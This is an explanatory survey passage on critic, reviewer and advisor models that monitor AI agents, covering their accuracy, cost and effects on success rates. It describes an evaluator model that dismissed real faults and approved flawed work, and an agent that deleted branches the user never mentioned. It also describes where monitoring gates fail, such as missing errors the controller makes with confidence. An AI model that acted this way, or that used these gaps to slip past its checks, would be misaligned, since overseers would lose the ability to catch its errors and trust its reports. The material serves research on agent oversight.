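The paper recommends replacing the critic with a sound validator that returns an error for a forbidden action instead of ending the run. This would stop every forbidden action, but the paper didn't test whether agents would then find a permitted one. A validator that checks one action at a time also wouldn't detect that a task is impossible if every action is legal. Detecting that requires a different program that can prove no plan exists.

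### A code reviewer that can run the code

Most software has no complete formal description, but a model critic can still gather evidence before it gives an opinion. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a reviewer for code changes. Earlier reviewers usually read only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. With only that context, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved it further.

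Both gains make sense if many review errors come from missing context. In the billing example, the change to `orders.py` looks correct on its own. A reviewer that can search the repository could find the sales report that groups orders by the same date and run it before and after the edit. It could also discover that a suspicious line is harmless because another file handles the case.

By the time of the report, OpenAI was using the reviewer on every proposed change to its own code. Among changes written entirely by its agent Codex in the cloud, the reviewer commented on 36%. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. An author can ignore a correct comment about something trivial, so the other 54% aren't all false alarms. The figures don't show how often the reviewer misses bugs, because they leave out bugs it didn't comment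 on.

A separate test covers some of those misses, using bugs that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer caught a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's code, and the difference grew when it had less time to think. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may miss the same bugs. The bugs in Codex's code could also have been harder to find. Access to the repository doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will recognise its own model's mistakes.

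Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the cost of a person checking it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage from a wrong one. Setting the expression above zero shows that a comment is worth making when

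$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}.$$

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. If the bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that would waste two minutes isn't worth making even when it is certain to be right, because checking it takes five.

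How much false alarms matter depends on who or what reads them. For automated checks used in training, OpenAI prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, since no developer has to read them. A critic inside an agent loop falls between these checks and a critic that reports to a developer. Its comments take up none of a person's time, but a controller that acts on a false alarm may replace good code with bad.

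The reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. That would be a mistake with any critic, especially one tuned to comment only when its confidence is high.

### An evaluator that uses the application

A reviewer that reads and runs code can still miss what a user would see. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic addressed this in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) with a harness of three Claude models, each with its own instructions. A planner expands a request of a few sentences into a specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator tries to use it.

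The evaluator uses Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tests the server's responses and the contents of the database. In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before the generator coded each feature, the two agreed in writing on what would count as done and how to test it. The part of a video-game maker that included the level editor had 27 such criteria. The evaluator then graded the result for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade was below the minimum, the work went back to the generator with a list of faults.

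Rajasekaran also gave the game-maker request to a single agent. Its application looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to the controls because the code connecting them to the game was broken. The harness produced a working game but cost over 20 times as much. The comparison covers only one request, which the planner had also expanded into 16 features, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

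The evaluator's individual findings are better evidence. In a later test, the harness built a music-production program, and the evaluator found two faults that a screenshot would not have shown. It praised the design but reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

In early runs, the evaluator was lenient even though it used the application. It found real problems, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran had to read its logs, find judgements that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions over several rounds. Even after that, it missed bugs in deeply nested features, and one level of the finished game had a wall too high to jump over.

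Because Claude can't hear, the evaluator could test whether the music program played a note but not whether the song was good. For visual design, Rajasekaran wrote criteria for judging taste, such as whether a page shows deliberate choices or only standard templates. The evaluator's scores generally rose from one version of a page to the next, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs. A line saying that the best designs are "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

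### Work with no ready check

Some research tasks involve experiments that return a score, and models can now do very well on these. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts and needed less than half as much compute to reach the same score, although this estimate is uncertain.

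Choosing which project to pursue is harder to check, because the result may arrive months later or never. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make this choice for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model must pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

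The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5 was only just above chance. No other model was clearly above chance.

The researchers' preferences aren't verified answers, because nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore describes people who had discussed the proposals, on pairs selected for being clear. The models had no such discussion, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

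Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A developer can correct for both biases, for instance by asking a second time with the order reversed. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but the other models showed no consistent gain.

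Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at picking which of two research directions experts had rated higher, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general agentic benchmarks. A controller making this choice would gain almost nothing from either model as a critic. Even Fable 5 would recommend the lower-rated direction about two times in five.

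## How much do critics improve an agent's results?

The direct test of a critic is to run the same controller on the same tasks with and without it.

### A small critic for a stronger controller

*Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller and small open Qwen3 models as critics in two tests with simulated users. On τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline and must follow the company's written policies. On UserBench, it recommends flights, apartments and other travel options to a user who only hints at some preferences.

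On τ-bench, the critic checks only actions that would change the company's records, and on UserBench it checks only final recommendations. It reads the conversation, the proposed action, and the policies or available options. The controller can then revise the action before the harness carries it out. In one case, a customer had an order of $1,166.98 but only $1,131 left on a credit card, and Claude proposed cancelling the order. The critic advised looking for cheaper versions of the same products, and Claude found enough of them to bring the total down to $1,130.85.

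To train a critic, Jiang and colleagues started from existing conversations and practice tasks. Claude attempted each task five times alone, and they kept the tasks it failed at least twice. They then ran those tasks again with a critic. If a run succeeded and the critic had objected at least once, they used every verdict in it as a training example for Qwen3-8B. They didn't check whether each verdict had helped, so some of the examples may be objections that made no difference.

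| Critic for Claude Sonnet 4 | τ-bench success | UserBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.2% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.3% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a critic | 65.5% | 41.8 |

Jiang and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent takes less ability than doing its work. The table partly supports this, since even a 4B critic improved the results of a much stronger controller. But larger Qwen critics did better than smaller ones, so ability still matters. Claude was the least helpful critic, but it was reviewing its own proposals, so the result could reflect either failures it shared with the controller or a lack of skill at reviewing. A better test would use a strong critic from another model family, which they didn't try.

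Some of the differences on τ-bench are also small. The untrained 8B critic raised the number of successful runs from 126 to 132 out of 250 on airline tasks, and from 400 to 423 out of 575 on retail tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic adds computation and delay, but don't measure either.

### Training a critic on whether the agent succeeds

Polezhaev and colleagues instead trained a critic on the effect of its advice. They stopped a run at a random step and had the critic write 16 alternative pieces of advice. A Qwen3-4B controller with fixed weights then ran the rest of the task once with each piece. Reinforcement learning made the critic more likely to write advice that led to success, so nobody had to label individual steps as right or wrong.

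The table shows success rates on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking two to four facts. The agent searches 20 supplied passages and can ask for advice up to three times.

| Controller | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained Qwen3-4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
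| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |

Adding a critic also meant giving the controller instructions to check its evidence. Those instructions can't explain most of the gain, because they were also added with the untrained critics. The test limited the context to 8,192 tokens, so the scores probably understate what the larger models can do.

The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. When the agent had to search Wikipedia, the three controllers that the critic hadn't trained with gained only 0.8 to 6.2 points. But the critic trained on those searches also helped Qwen3.8-27B with customer service, raising its success rate from 50.3% to 58.1% on 40 retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on 20 airline tasks.

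A critic may need retraining when the controller changes. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the Qwen3-4B controller on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, at 49.7%. The existing critic raised the score to only 51.7%, while a new critic trained with the improved controller raised it to 63.6%. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) reports that adapting the critic as the controller changed also brought further gains in creative writing and research reports.

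The critic adds a modest amount of text to a run, since controllers usually called the critic only once and each critique on MuSiQue was at most 512 tokens long. Training takes more computation. It used eight H100 processors, and the method works only if the harness can restore the same state many times.

### Comparing kinds of intervention

In their study of when to intervene, Li, Duan and colleagues also compared four kinds of message that a harness can add to the controller's context. They trained a small monitor for each kind. After a run ended, the monitor, which had no access to the outcome, could rewind the run to one step and insert a message there. They limited how often it could disturb successful runs. The table gives the gains for Gemma-4-31B on AppWorld (a set of simulated apps), ALFWorld (a household game) and WebShop (a simulated shop).

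| What the controller receives | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop | Tokens to produce it on AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline score) | 69.0 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Advice from Gemma, using notes on its past failures | +4.5 | +10.7 | +5.5 | 3,589 |
| Gemma's reflection on its goal and progress | +0.8 | +8.0 | +2.6 | 2,261 |
| A critique from Gemma, after checking the environment | +2.2 | +5.6 | +5.1 | 6,300 |
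| The next action, written by the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +1.9 | +5.5 | +4.6 | 6,515 |

The best advice came from the controller's own model, using notes on mistakes it had made on other tasks. So knowing how a controller tends to fail can help more than using a stronger model to advise it. Polezhaev and colleagues found something similar on DeepDive, a set of web research questions. Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from advice on what to search for, while Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had enough and benefited most from advice to answer.

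With Gemma, the message accounted for only 4% to 11% of the cost of an intervention, and the steps the agent took after rewinding accounted for the rest. Building the monitors was also expensive, because Li and colleagues had to measure the effects of about 82,000 interventions.

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a critic for coding agents that tracks each objection until the problem is solved. It reviews the run at regular intervals and after events such as a repeated action or a claim to be finished. It raises one problem at a time and states in advance what would count as solving it. A separate audit can reject the objection before the controller reads it. Later reviews check whether the problem remains, because an agent can follow the advice and still fail the same test.

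Opera, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, raised the success rate of a Qwen3.8-27B controller from 65.9% to 73.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), from 75.3% to 79.3% on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and from 32.4% to 41.3% on DeepSWE, a harder set of engineering tasks. Four rival critics also improved the results on all three benchmarks. Opera beat the best of them by only 0.6 to 1.9 points, less than the typical variation between repeated runs, so the evidence that a critic helps here is much stronger than the evidence for Opera's design.

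### Using critiques to retrain the controller

All of these critics add a message while the agent is working. Developers can also train the controller on critiques and then run it without a critic. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, an expert model reads a controller's past runs and writes a critique and a corrected action for each wrong action. The controller is then trained to produce the critique followed by the correction, with the mistake still in its context.

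The researchers tested this on customer service tasks and on WebShop. In customer service, Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, succeeded on 24.5% of tasks before training, 35.9% after training on only corrected actions, and 46.6% after training on both corrected actions and critiques. Across four models and both kinds of task, adding critiques raised success by an average of 8.4 points over training on only corrected actions. Even models trained only on critiques did better than those trained only on corrected actions.

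The expert, Gemma 4 31B, could usually read the reference actions and the grading criteria, which a critic couldn't do during a real task. When the expert couldn't read them, the three smaller models scored 7.5 points lower on average after training. Gemma 4 31B also improved from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service after training on critiques of its own runs. But it could read the reference actions and grading criteria when it wrote those critiques, so this result doesn't show that it could find its own mistakes unaided.

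Mei and colleagues retrained a small controller, Qwen3.5-9B, on successful runs in which a critic had guided it. Without a critic present, its success rate on new SWE-Bench Pro projects rose from 28.7% to 38.9%. Training it on a stronger model's runs instead raised that rate to a similar 39.5%, but lowered its success rate on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%. Training on the critic-guided runs caused no such drop, probably because the small model had produced every action in them itself.

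Retraining avoids calls to a critic, but if the retrained controller misreads a request, no other component checks the action before the harness carries it out. Retraining also requires access to the controller's weights, whereas Jiang and colleagues could add a critic to Claude without changing it. Developers can combine the two methods, as Polezhaev and colleagues did by training the controller and then adding a critic.

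### How a critic can lower success

A critic changes the success rate by rescuing some runs that would have failed and spoiling some that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues express this in terms of the controller's failure rate without a critic, $p$, the share of failures that the critic rescues, $r$, and the share of successes that it spoils, $d$:

$$\Delta_{\text{success}} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

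A critic improves results only if $p > d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the controller's failure rate without the critic, $r$ is the share of failures the critic corrects, and $d$ is the share of successes it spoils. In a trial on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of tasks without a critic. The critic corrected 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, because there were so few successes to spoil. At the same values of $r$ and $d$, a controller that failed only 40% of the time would lose about 29 points.

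A critic that predicts failure well can still lower an agent's success rate. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic in these experiments rated the step from the failing run as riskier 94% of the time. When it undid risky steps on HotpotQA questions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to about 38%, while GLM-4.7's fell by less than two percentage points. The two controllers differed in how well they handled having a step undone, which a test of the critic's accuracy wouldn't measure.

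The critic made Qwen-3-8B less accurate, mostly because the interruptions themselves hurt its performance. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly with no critic, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the harness interrupted it just as often but at random.

The wording of an objection can also distract the controller. Another version of the critic let the action go ahead but added a warning. Removing the warning's text while keeping the rest of the procedure raised Qwen-3-8B's success from 49.7% to 52.0%, but lowered GLM-4.7's from 71.0% to 68.7%.

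Whether a critic harms results can also depend on the task. In the study by Polezhaev and colleagues, the untrained Kimi K3 critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on retail tasks from 50.3% to 59.7% but lowered it on airline tasks from 74.4% to 62.5%, so testing only on retail tasks would have missed the harm.

A critic can also waste effort on faults that don't matter or on unnecessary research. For this reason, Opera's audit rejects optional tidying and reminders that add no new evidence. Polezhaev and colleagues suggest that advice to search further distracts Qwen3.8-27B, which already searches too much.

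### Do the gains shrink as controllers get stronger?

Critics usually raise an agent's score. Mei and colleagues found that the gain in points tended to shrink as the controller's unaided success rose. Qwen3.5-9B gained 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, more than the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained little on the benchmarks where it was already strong, but substantially on the harder DeepSWE. A controller can also be too weak to benefit. Qwen3.5-9B solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without a critic.

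A stronger controller leaves fewer failures to fix, so a critic can add fewer points without being less effective. On MuSiQue, the trained critic added 13.2 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12.4 for Kimi K3 and 9.3 for Qwen3.8-27B. Those gains equal 18%, 20% and 17% of each controller's failures, so the critic's effectiveness hardly changed. The smaller gain still matters to a developer, because the critic costs about as much to run but prevents fewer failures.

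The gain from a critic can shrink as the controller gets closer to it in size. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that labels each proposed step as critical, exploratory or unproductive, and replaces unproductive steps with its own reasoning and action. Across six benchmarks for web search, command-line work and software, adding this critic beat the best alternative by an average of 6.7 points with a 4B controller, 5.2 with a 9B controller and 3.2 with a 35B controller. The critic was trained from the same 35B model, so some of the gain with the smaller controllers comes from a larger model doing part of the work.

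None of these experiments used one of the strongest current models as the controller. A very strong controller might make so few mistakes that a critic would spoil more runs than it rescued, or it might handle the critic's mistaken objections better. The results for weaker models don't show which effect would be larger.

### Did the controller alone get the same compute?

An agent with a critic uses more computation than one without, and some of the gain may come from the extra chances to get a step right. Jiang, Polezhaev, Mei and their colleagues compared the assisted controller with one that had no additional attempts, so they can't separate the effect of the critic's judgment from that of the extra attempts. Jiang and colleagues come closest with two versions in which Claude reviewed itself, which used extra computation but no second model. These reached 61.0% and 61.3% on τ-bench, compared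 with 63.2% with the untrained 8B critic. The retrained controllers in *Beyond Corrected Actions* work alone, so they avoid this problem at run time.

In the most direct control, Li, Duan and colleagues rewound each run to the same step and let the agent continue with no message. This repeats nearly all of the extra work except writing the advice. On ALFWorld, advice based on past failures had raised Gemma's success rate by 10.7 points and Qwen3.6-35B's by 25.9. Subtracting the effect of rewinding alone left gains of 5.0 and 17.3 points, so more than half of Gemma's gain came from having a second chance. On AppWorld, rewinding alone brought no benefit, and the advice itself added 5.2 points for Gemma and 1.4 for Qwen.

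Sun and colleagues compared their critic with giving the controller extra attempts. One baseline sampled three actions at each step, and another produced up to three complete runs. In both, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the best. The critic beat both baselines on all six benchmarks with all three controllers. The amounts of computation weren't exactly equal, but three attempts are a generous allowance for the controller. However, the critic had the advantage of training on about 52 billion tokens of similar work, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose using only a prompt.

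## When is a review worth its cost?

A critic uses computation on every decision it reviews, including the many that need no correction. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, tested an agent in the household game ALFWorld. It used about 55,000 tokens per task without a critic and 273,000 with a critic at every step. Reviewing fewer steps avoids most of the extra token use, but the harness then needs a way to pick the steps where a review would help.

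### Why reviewing every step is expensive

Each review is an extra model call, and the critic usually has to read the history to judge the next action. If it reads the same history as the controller at every step, it roughly doubles the total input, and its output adds to that.

Caching makes it much cheaper for the controller to reread its history, but the critic can't use the controller's cache. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, explains that a prompt cache works for only one model, so a different model has to process the history again. The same model also has to reprocess it if its opening instructions differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, one uncached review of a 100,000-token history costs 80 cents, as much as forty cached rereads.

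The controller also has to wait for the review to finish. If the wait is longer than the cache's lifetime, which is five minutes by default, the controller's next step has to write the whole history into the cache again, which costs 1.25 times the normal input price.

Asking the controller to check its own work avoids a second reading by a critic but still adds steps. In a customer-support test, Martin found that the instruction "verify twice" led Claude Opus 5 to repeat the order lookup for every refund.

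### The decision rule

Park and colleagues base their method on the value of information, meaning how much a decision improves on average if the decision-maker learns something first. Let $P$ be the chance that the controller's next action is wrong, $\kappa$ the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action, $\gamma$ the value of a correction and $c$ the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost when

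$$\kappa\gamma P > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P > \frac{c}{\kappa\gamma}.$$

Suppose a review costs 2 cents, the critic corrects half of all errors, and a correction is worth 40 cents. A review is then worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 10%.

This rule leaves out the harm a critic can do. When Li and colleagues intervened once in every run on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate fell by 9.9 points. If $d$ is the chance that the critic spoils a good action, and $h$ is the loss when it does, the condition becomes

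$$\kappa\gamma P > c + (1-P)\,d\,h.$$

A critic that spoils 5% of good actions, at a loss of 40 cents each, raises the threshold in the example from 10% to 18%.

The stakes can affect whether a review is worth its cost far more. If the wrong action would delete work worth $400, and wrongly blocking a good one still costs only 40 cents, a review is worthwhile even when the chance of an error is one in 5,000.

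### How SAG decides when to ask

Nobody knows $P$ before each action, so the harness needs a cheap estimate. Park and colleagues' system, SAG (Self-improving Agent with Gated critique), takes it from the controller's own probabilities:

1. The controller writes its reasoning. The harness then calculates how likely the controller is to choose each action that the environment allows. It averages over the tokens in each action, so that long actions aren't at a disadvantage, and scales the results into probabilities $q(a)$ that add up to 1.
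2. The harness calculates the normalised entropy, which is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when every action is equally likely. If $|A|$ is the number of allowed actions, this is

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log |A|}\sum_{a} q(a)\log q(a).$$

3. It calculates the margin between the two most likely actions, $m = \log q(a_1) - \log q(a_2)$.
4. It adds 1 to the entropy if the margin is below 0.2. If the resulting score is above 0.4, it calls the critic.
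5. The critic reads the task, the controller's reasoning and the allowed actions, and returns an action with a short reason. The harness carries out the critic's action.

If three allowed actions have probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the entropy is $(0.347 + 0.359 + 0.150)/1.099 = 0.78$ and the margin is $\log(0.50/0.45) = 0.11$. The table compares this case with two others.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Score | Does the harness call the critic? |
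|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 1.78 | Yes |
| 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.24 | 3.44 | 0.24 | No |
| 0.49, 0.49, and 18 others sharing 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.28 | Yes |

The last case shows why SAG needs the margin. The controller gives two actions nearly equal probability, but the entropy is low because the other eighteen have almost none. Something similar happened when an agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. After it carried the first pillow to the sofa, its next decision had an entropy of 0.20 and a margin of 0.06. The critic's feedback was to put the pillow down before fetching the second.

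### How much of the gain comes from the critic?

The table gives success rates and tokens per task with Qwen2.5-7B as both controller and critic. LAC is an existing method that calls a critic at every step.

| Test | Controller alone (ReAct) | LAC | SAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household game) | 24.6%, 55,000 | 61.2%, 339,000 | 78.3%, 56,000 |
| BabyAI-Text (instructions in a grid world) | 36.0%, 55,000 | 47.0%, 436,000 | 70.0%, 78,000 |
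| WebShop (simulated shop) | 11.0%, 12,000 | 25.0%, 82,000 | 37.0%, 9,000 |

Park and colleagues also tried Llama and Mistral models of similar size. SAG beat the unaided controller in all nine combinations of model and test, by 7.5 to 53.7 points.

SAG also retrains the controller after every ten successful tasks, using all the successful runs so far. Those runs include actions that the critic chose, so the controller gradually learns to make some of the critic's corrections itself. To separate the two effects, Park and colleagues froze the controller before and after retraining and tested it with and without the critic. These are the success rates on 140 ALFWorld tasks that weren't in the training runs:

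| | Controller alone | Controller with gated critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 25.7% | 70.7% |
| After retraining | 43.4% | 80.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the critic, which adds 45 points before any retraining. Retraining adds another 10 and halves the number of reviews, from 2.85 per task to 1.41. Retraining achieves much less if the controller learns only from its own successes. In a separate run with retraining but no critic, the success rate was 30.2%.

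It is less clear that SAG's gate, the rule that picks which steps to review, improves success compared with reviewing every step. Park and colleagues report two different ALFWorld results for a critic without the gate, 62.0% and 74.8%, and don't explain the difference. It is more certain that the gate saves tokens, because both versions without it used about five times as many as SAG.

SAG would be harder to apply to most current agents. Its main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models gained less. On ALFWorld, a 14B controller scored 77.2% without SAG and 82.1% with it. Switching from the 7B model to the 14B one raised the score almost as much as adding SAG to the 7B model. The test environments also list the allowed actions in advance, whereas a coding agent can write any command, so there is no list over which to calculate the entropy. Many commercial models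 also don't provide the probabilities needed for the calculation.

### Controllers that are confidently wrong

A gate like this can't catch errors the controller makes with confidence. Park and colleagues justify the gate by treating $q(a)$ as the chance that an action is correct, which puts the chance of an error at 50% in the first case above and 6% in the second. If the controller is actually wrong in 30% of cases like the second, those cases are well worth reviewing, but the harness never sends them for review.

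The branch deletion could easily have been such a case, since a missing fact doesn't necessarily make a controller uncertain. The request mentioned old branches, the list contained some, and nothing in the history suggested a different action.

Park and colleagues acknowledge this failure, and one of their checks suggests how common it might be. They compared a controller's first choices in 178 BabyAI situations with those of a program written to solve the game. The two disagreed in 17.8% of situations in the lowest-scoring quarter and 45.5% in the highest-scoring quarter. Just over a third of all disagreements came from the lower-scoring half. A disagreement isn't always an error, since the game often allows more than one good move.

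The critic misses every error that the gate doesn't send to it. If the gate sends 60% of errors to a critic that catches 80% of the errors it reads, the system catches 48% of all errors.

Other measures of uncertainty have similar problems. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them, which together identified failing runs moderately well. But within a failed run, even the best measure barely predicted which steps would benefit from an intervention, with a typical rank correlation of 0.15. The monitors they trained beat the strongest of five existing uncertainty-based methods in 11 of 12 settings, by an average of 2.9 points, but need new training data for each agent and type of task.

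High uncertainty can even be a sign that extra computation won't help. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that the relationship between entropy and the benefit of extra computation reverses between model families. On a fact-checking test, a method that took five votes when the controller seemed uncertain used 16 times the computation and lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate from 37.0% to 32.2%. SAG improved results for three model families with the same thresholds, so a gate can work across families, but the reversal is a reason to retest a gate after changing the controller.

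Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a related choice, in which a weak model can hand the task to a stronger one. Let $b$ be the weak model's chance of success and $s$ the strong model's. If $c_s$ is the extra cost of switching, after subtracting the work the weak model no longer has to do, and $L$ is the loss from a wrong answer, then switching immediately is better than letting the weak model finish when

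$$b < s - \frac{c_s}{L}.$$

If the strong model succeeds 90% of the time, switching to it costs an extra $1 and a wrong answer costs $10, the weak model should hand over whenever its own chance of success is below 80%. Shaikh proves a limit on the money wasted through errors in estimating $b$, and concludes that improving this estimate matters more than refining the rule.

Looking at the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities can improve the estimate. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh et al., 2026) records this activity during a weak model's past successes and failures, then hands control to Claude Opus 5 when a new state looks more like the failures. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, this system succeeded 73.7% of the time with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weak model. Using Opus throughout gave a similar 72.9%, but the combined system cost 19% less, at 41 cents per task. Across four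 weak models, handing over the same share of tasks at random scored 6.6 to 11.9 points lower.

This approach might catch a confident error that resembles a past failure, but probably not a new kind of error. It also requires access to the weak model's internal activity, so a developer can't use it when the weak model is available only through an API.

### Reviewing actions that are hard to undo

A harness can also choose which actions to review by how much damage they could do, regardless of the controller's confidence. Under the decision rule, a large enough $\gamma$ makes a review worthwhile even when an error is very unlikely. Claude Code's approval reviewer works broadly this way, and limits the overhead with a quick first filter that sends only suspicious actions to a slower second stage.

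Classifying actions by risk is often easier than estimating the chance of an error. For instance, a rule that flags deletions for review would have sent the branch deletion to a critic. But it would miss a wrong diagnosis in the billing example, because that error begins with a harmless read and causes damage several steps later.

### Letting the controller ask an advisor

Anthropic's advisor tools, introduced in April 2026, let a cheaper controller consult a stronger model, which reads the whole conversation at each call. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the advisor typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including its reasoning, and developers pay the advisor model's rates for them.

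With Claude Fable 5.2 as the advisor, reading a 50,000-token transcript costs 40 cents and writing 1,600 tokens costs about 6 cents. Developers can turn on caching for the advisor, which starts to save money at about three calls per conversation. However, Anthropic says that each call in Claude Code processes the whole transcript again.

An advisor can still lower the total cost, because good advice can shorten the run and the cheaper model does most of the work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs. Claude Sonnet 5* lists input prices of $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 and $2 for Sonnet 5. The table gives Anthropic's published results for three pairings. The last row adds figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, which reports that Sonnet called the advisor about once per task.

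| Controller and advisor | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual (coding) | 2.7 points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% less than Sonnet alone |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp (web research) | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone | More than Haiku alone, but 85% less than Sonnet alone |
| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro (coding) | About 92% of Fable 5's score | 63% of Fable 5's cost |

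Some of the saving in the first row may come from a difference in extended reasoning rather than from the advisor. According to Anthropic, Sonnet used extended reasoning when it worked alone but not when it had an advisor. In two other tests, neither version used extended reasoning, and Sonnet with an advisor still scored higher and cost less.

A fair comparison should also include the stronger model working alone with less reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends starting with the most capable model, because it often needs fewer steps and can cost less per task despite its higher price per token. Martin reports that, on a difficult coding test, raising Fable 5's effort setting from lowest to highest increased its cost per task from $5.35 to $19.00 and its score from 11.5% to 30.9%.

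### Reviews at fixed points

If the controller decides when to consult the advisor, it may not ask when it is confident but wrong. Anthropic says controllers tend to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. A reminder early in the run raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, but had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the controller would normally first consult the advisor at its seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had little to read.

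A fixed checkpoint triggers a review whether or not the controller recognises a difficulty. Anthropic's suggested instructions for Haiku require an advisor call before the first action that changes anything, even a one-line edit, and another before the controller declares the task finished. Compared with the default instructions, a close variant raised Haiku's success on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4 points. A similar rule helped Opus on tasks where it had been calling the advisor too rarely, but made almost no difference on a mixture of tasks because it also led to unnecessary calls.

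In the branch incident, listing the branches changed nothing, so the deletion would have been the first action to require a call to the advisor. The advisor would have reviewed the request and the exact command before any branch was lost, regardless of the controller's confidence. To catch the mistake, it would still have had to detect that the user never mentioned remote branches.

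## Can a reviewing model replace human approval of an agent's actions?

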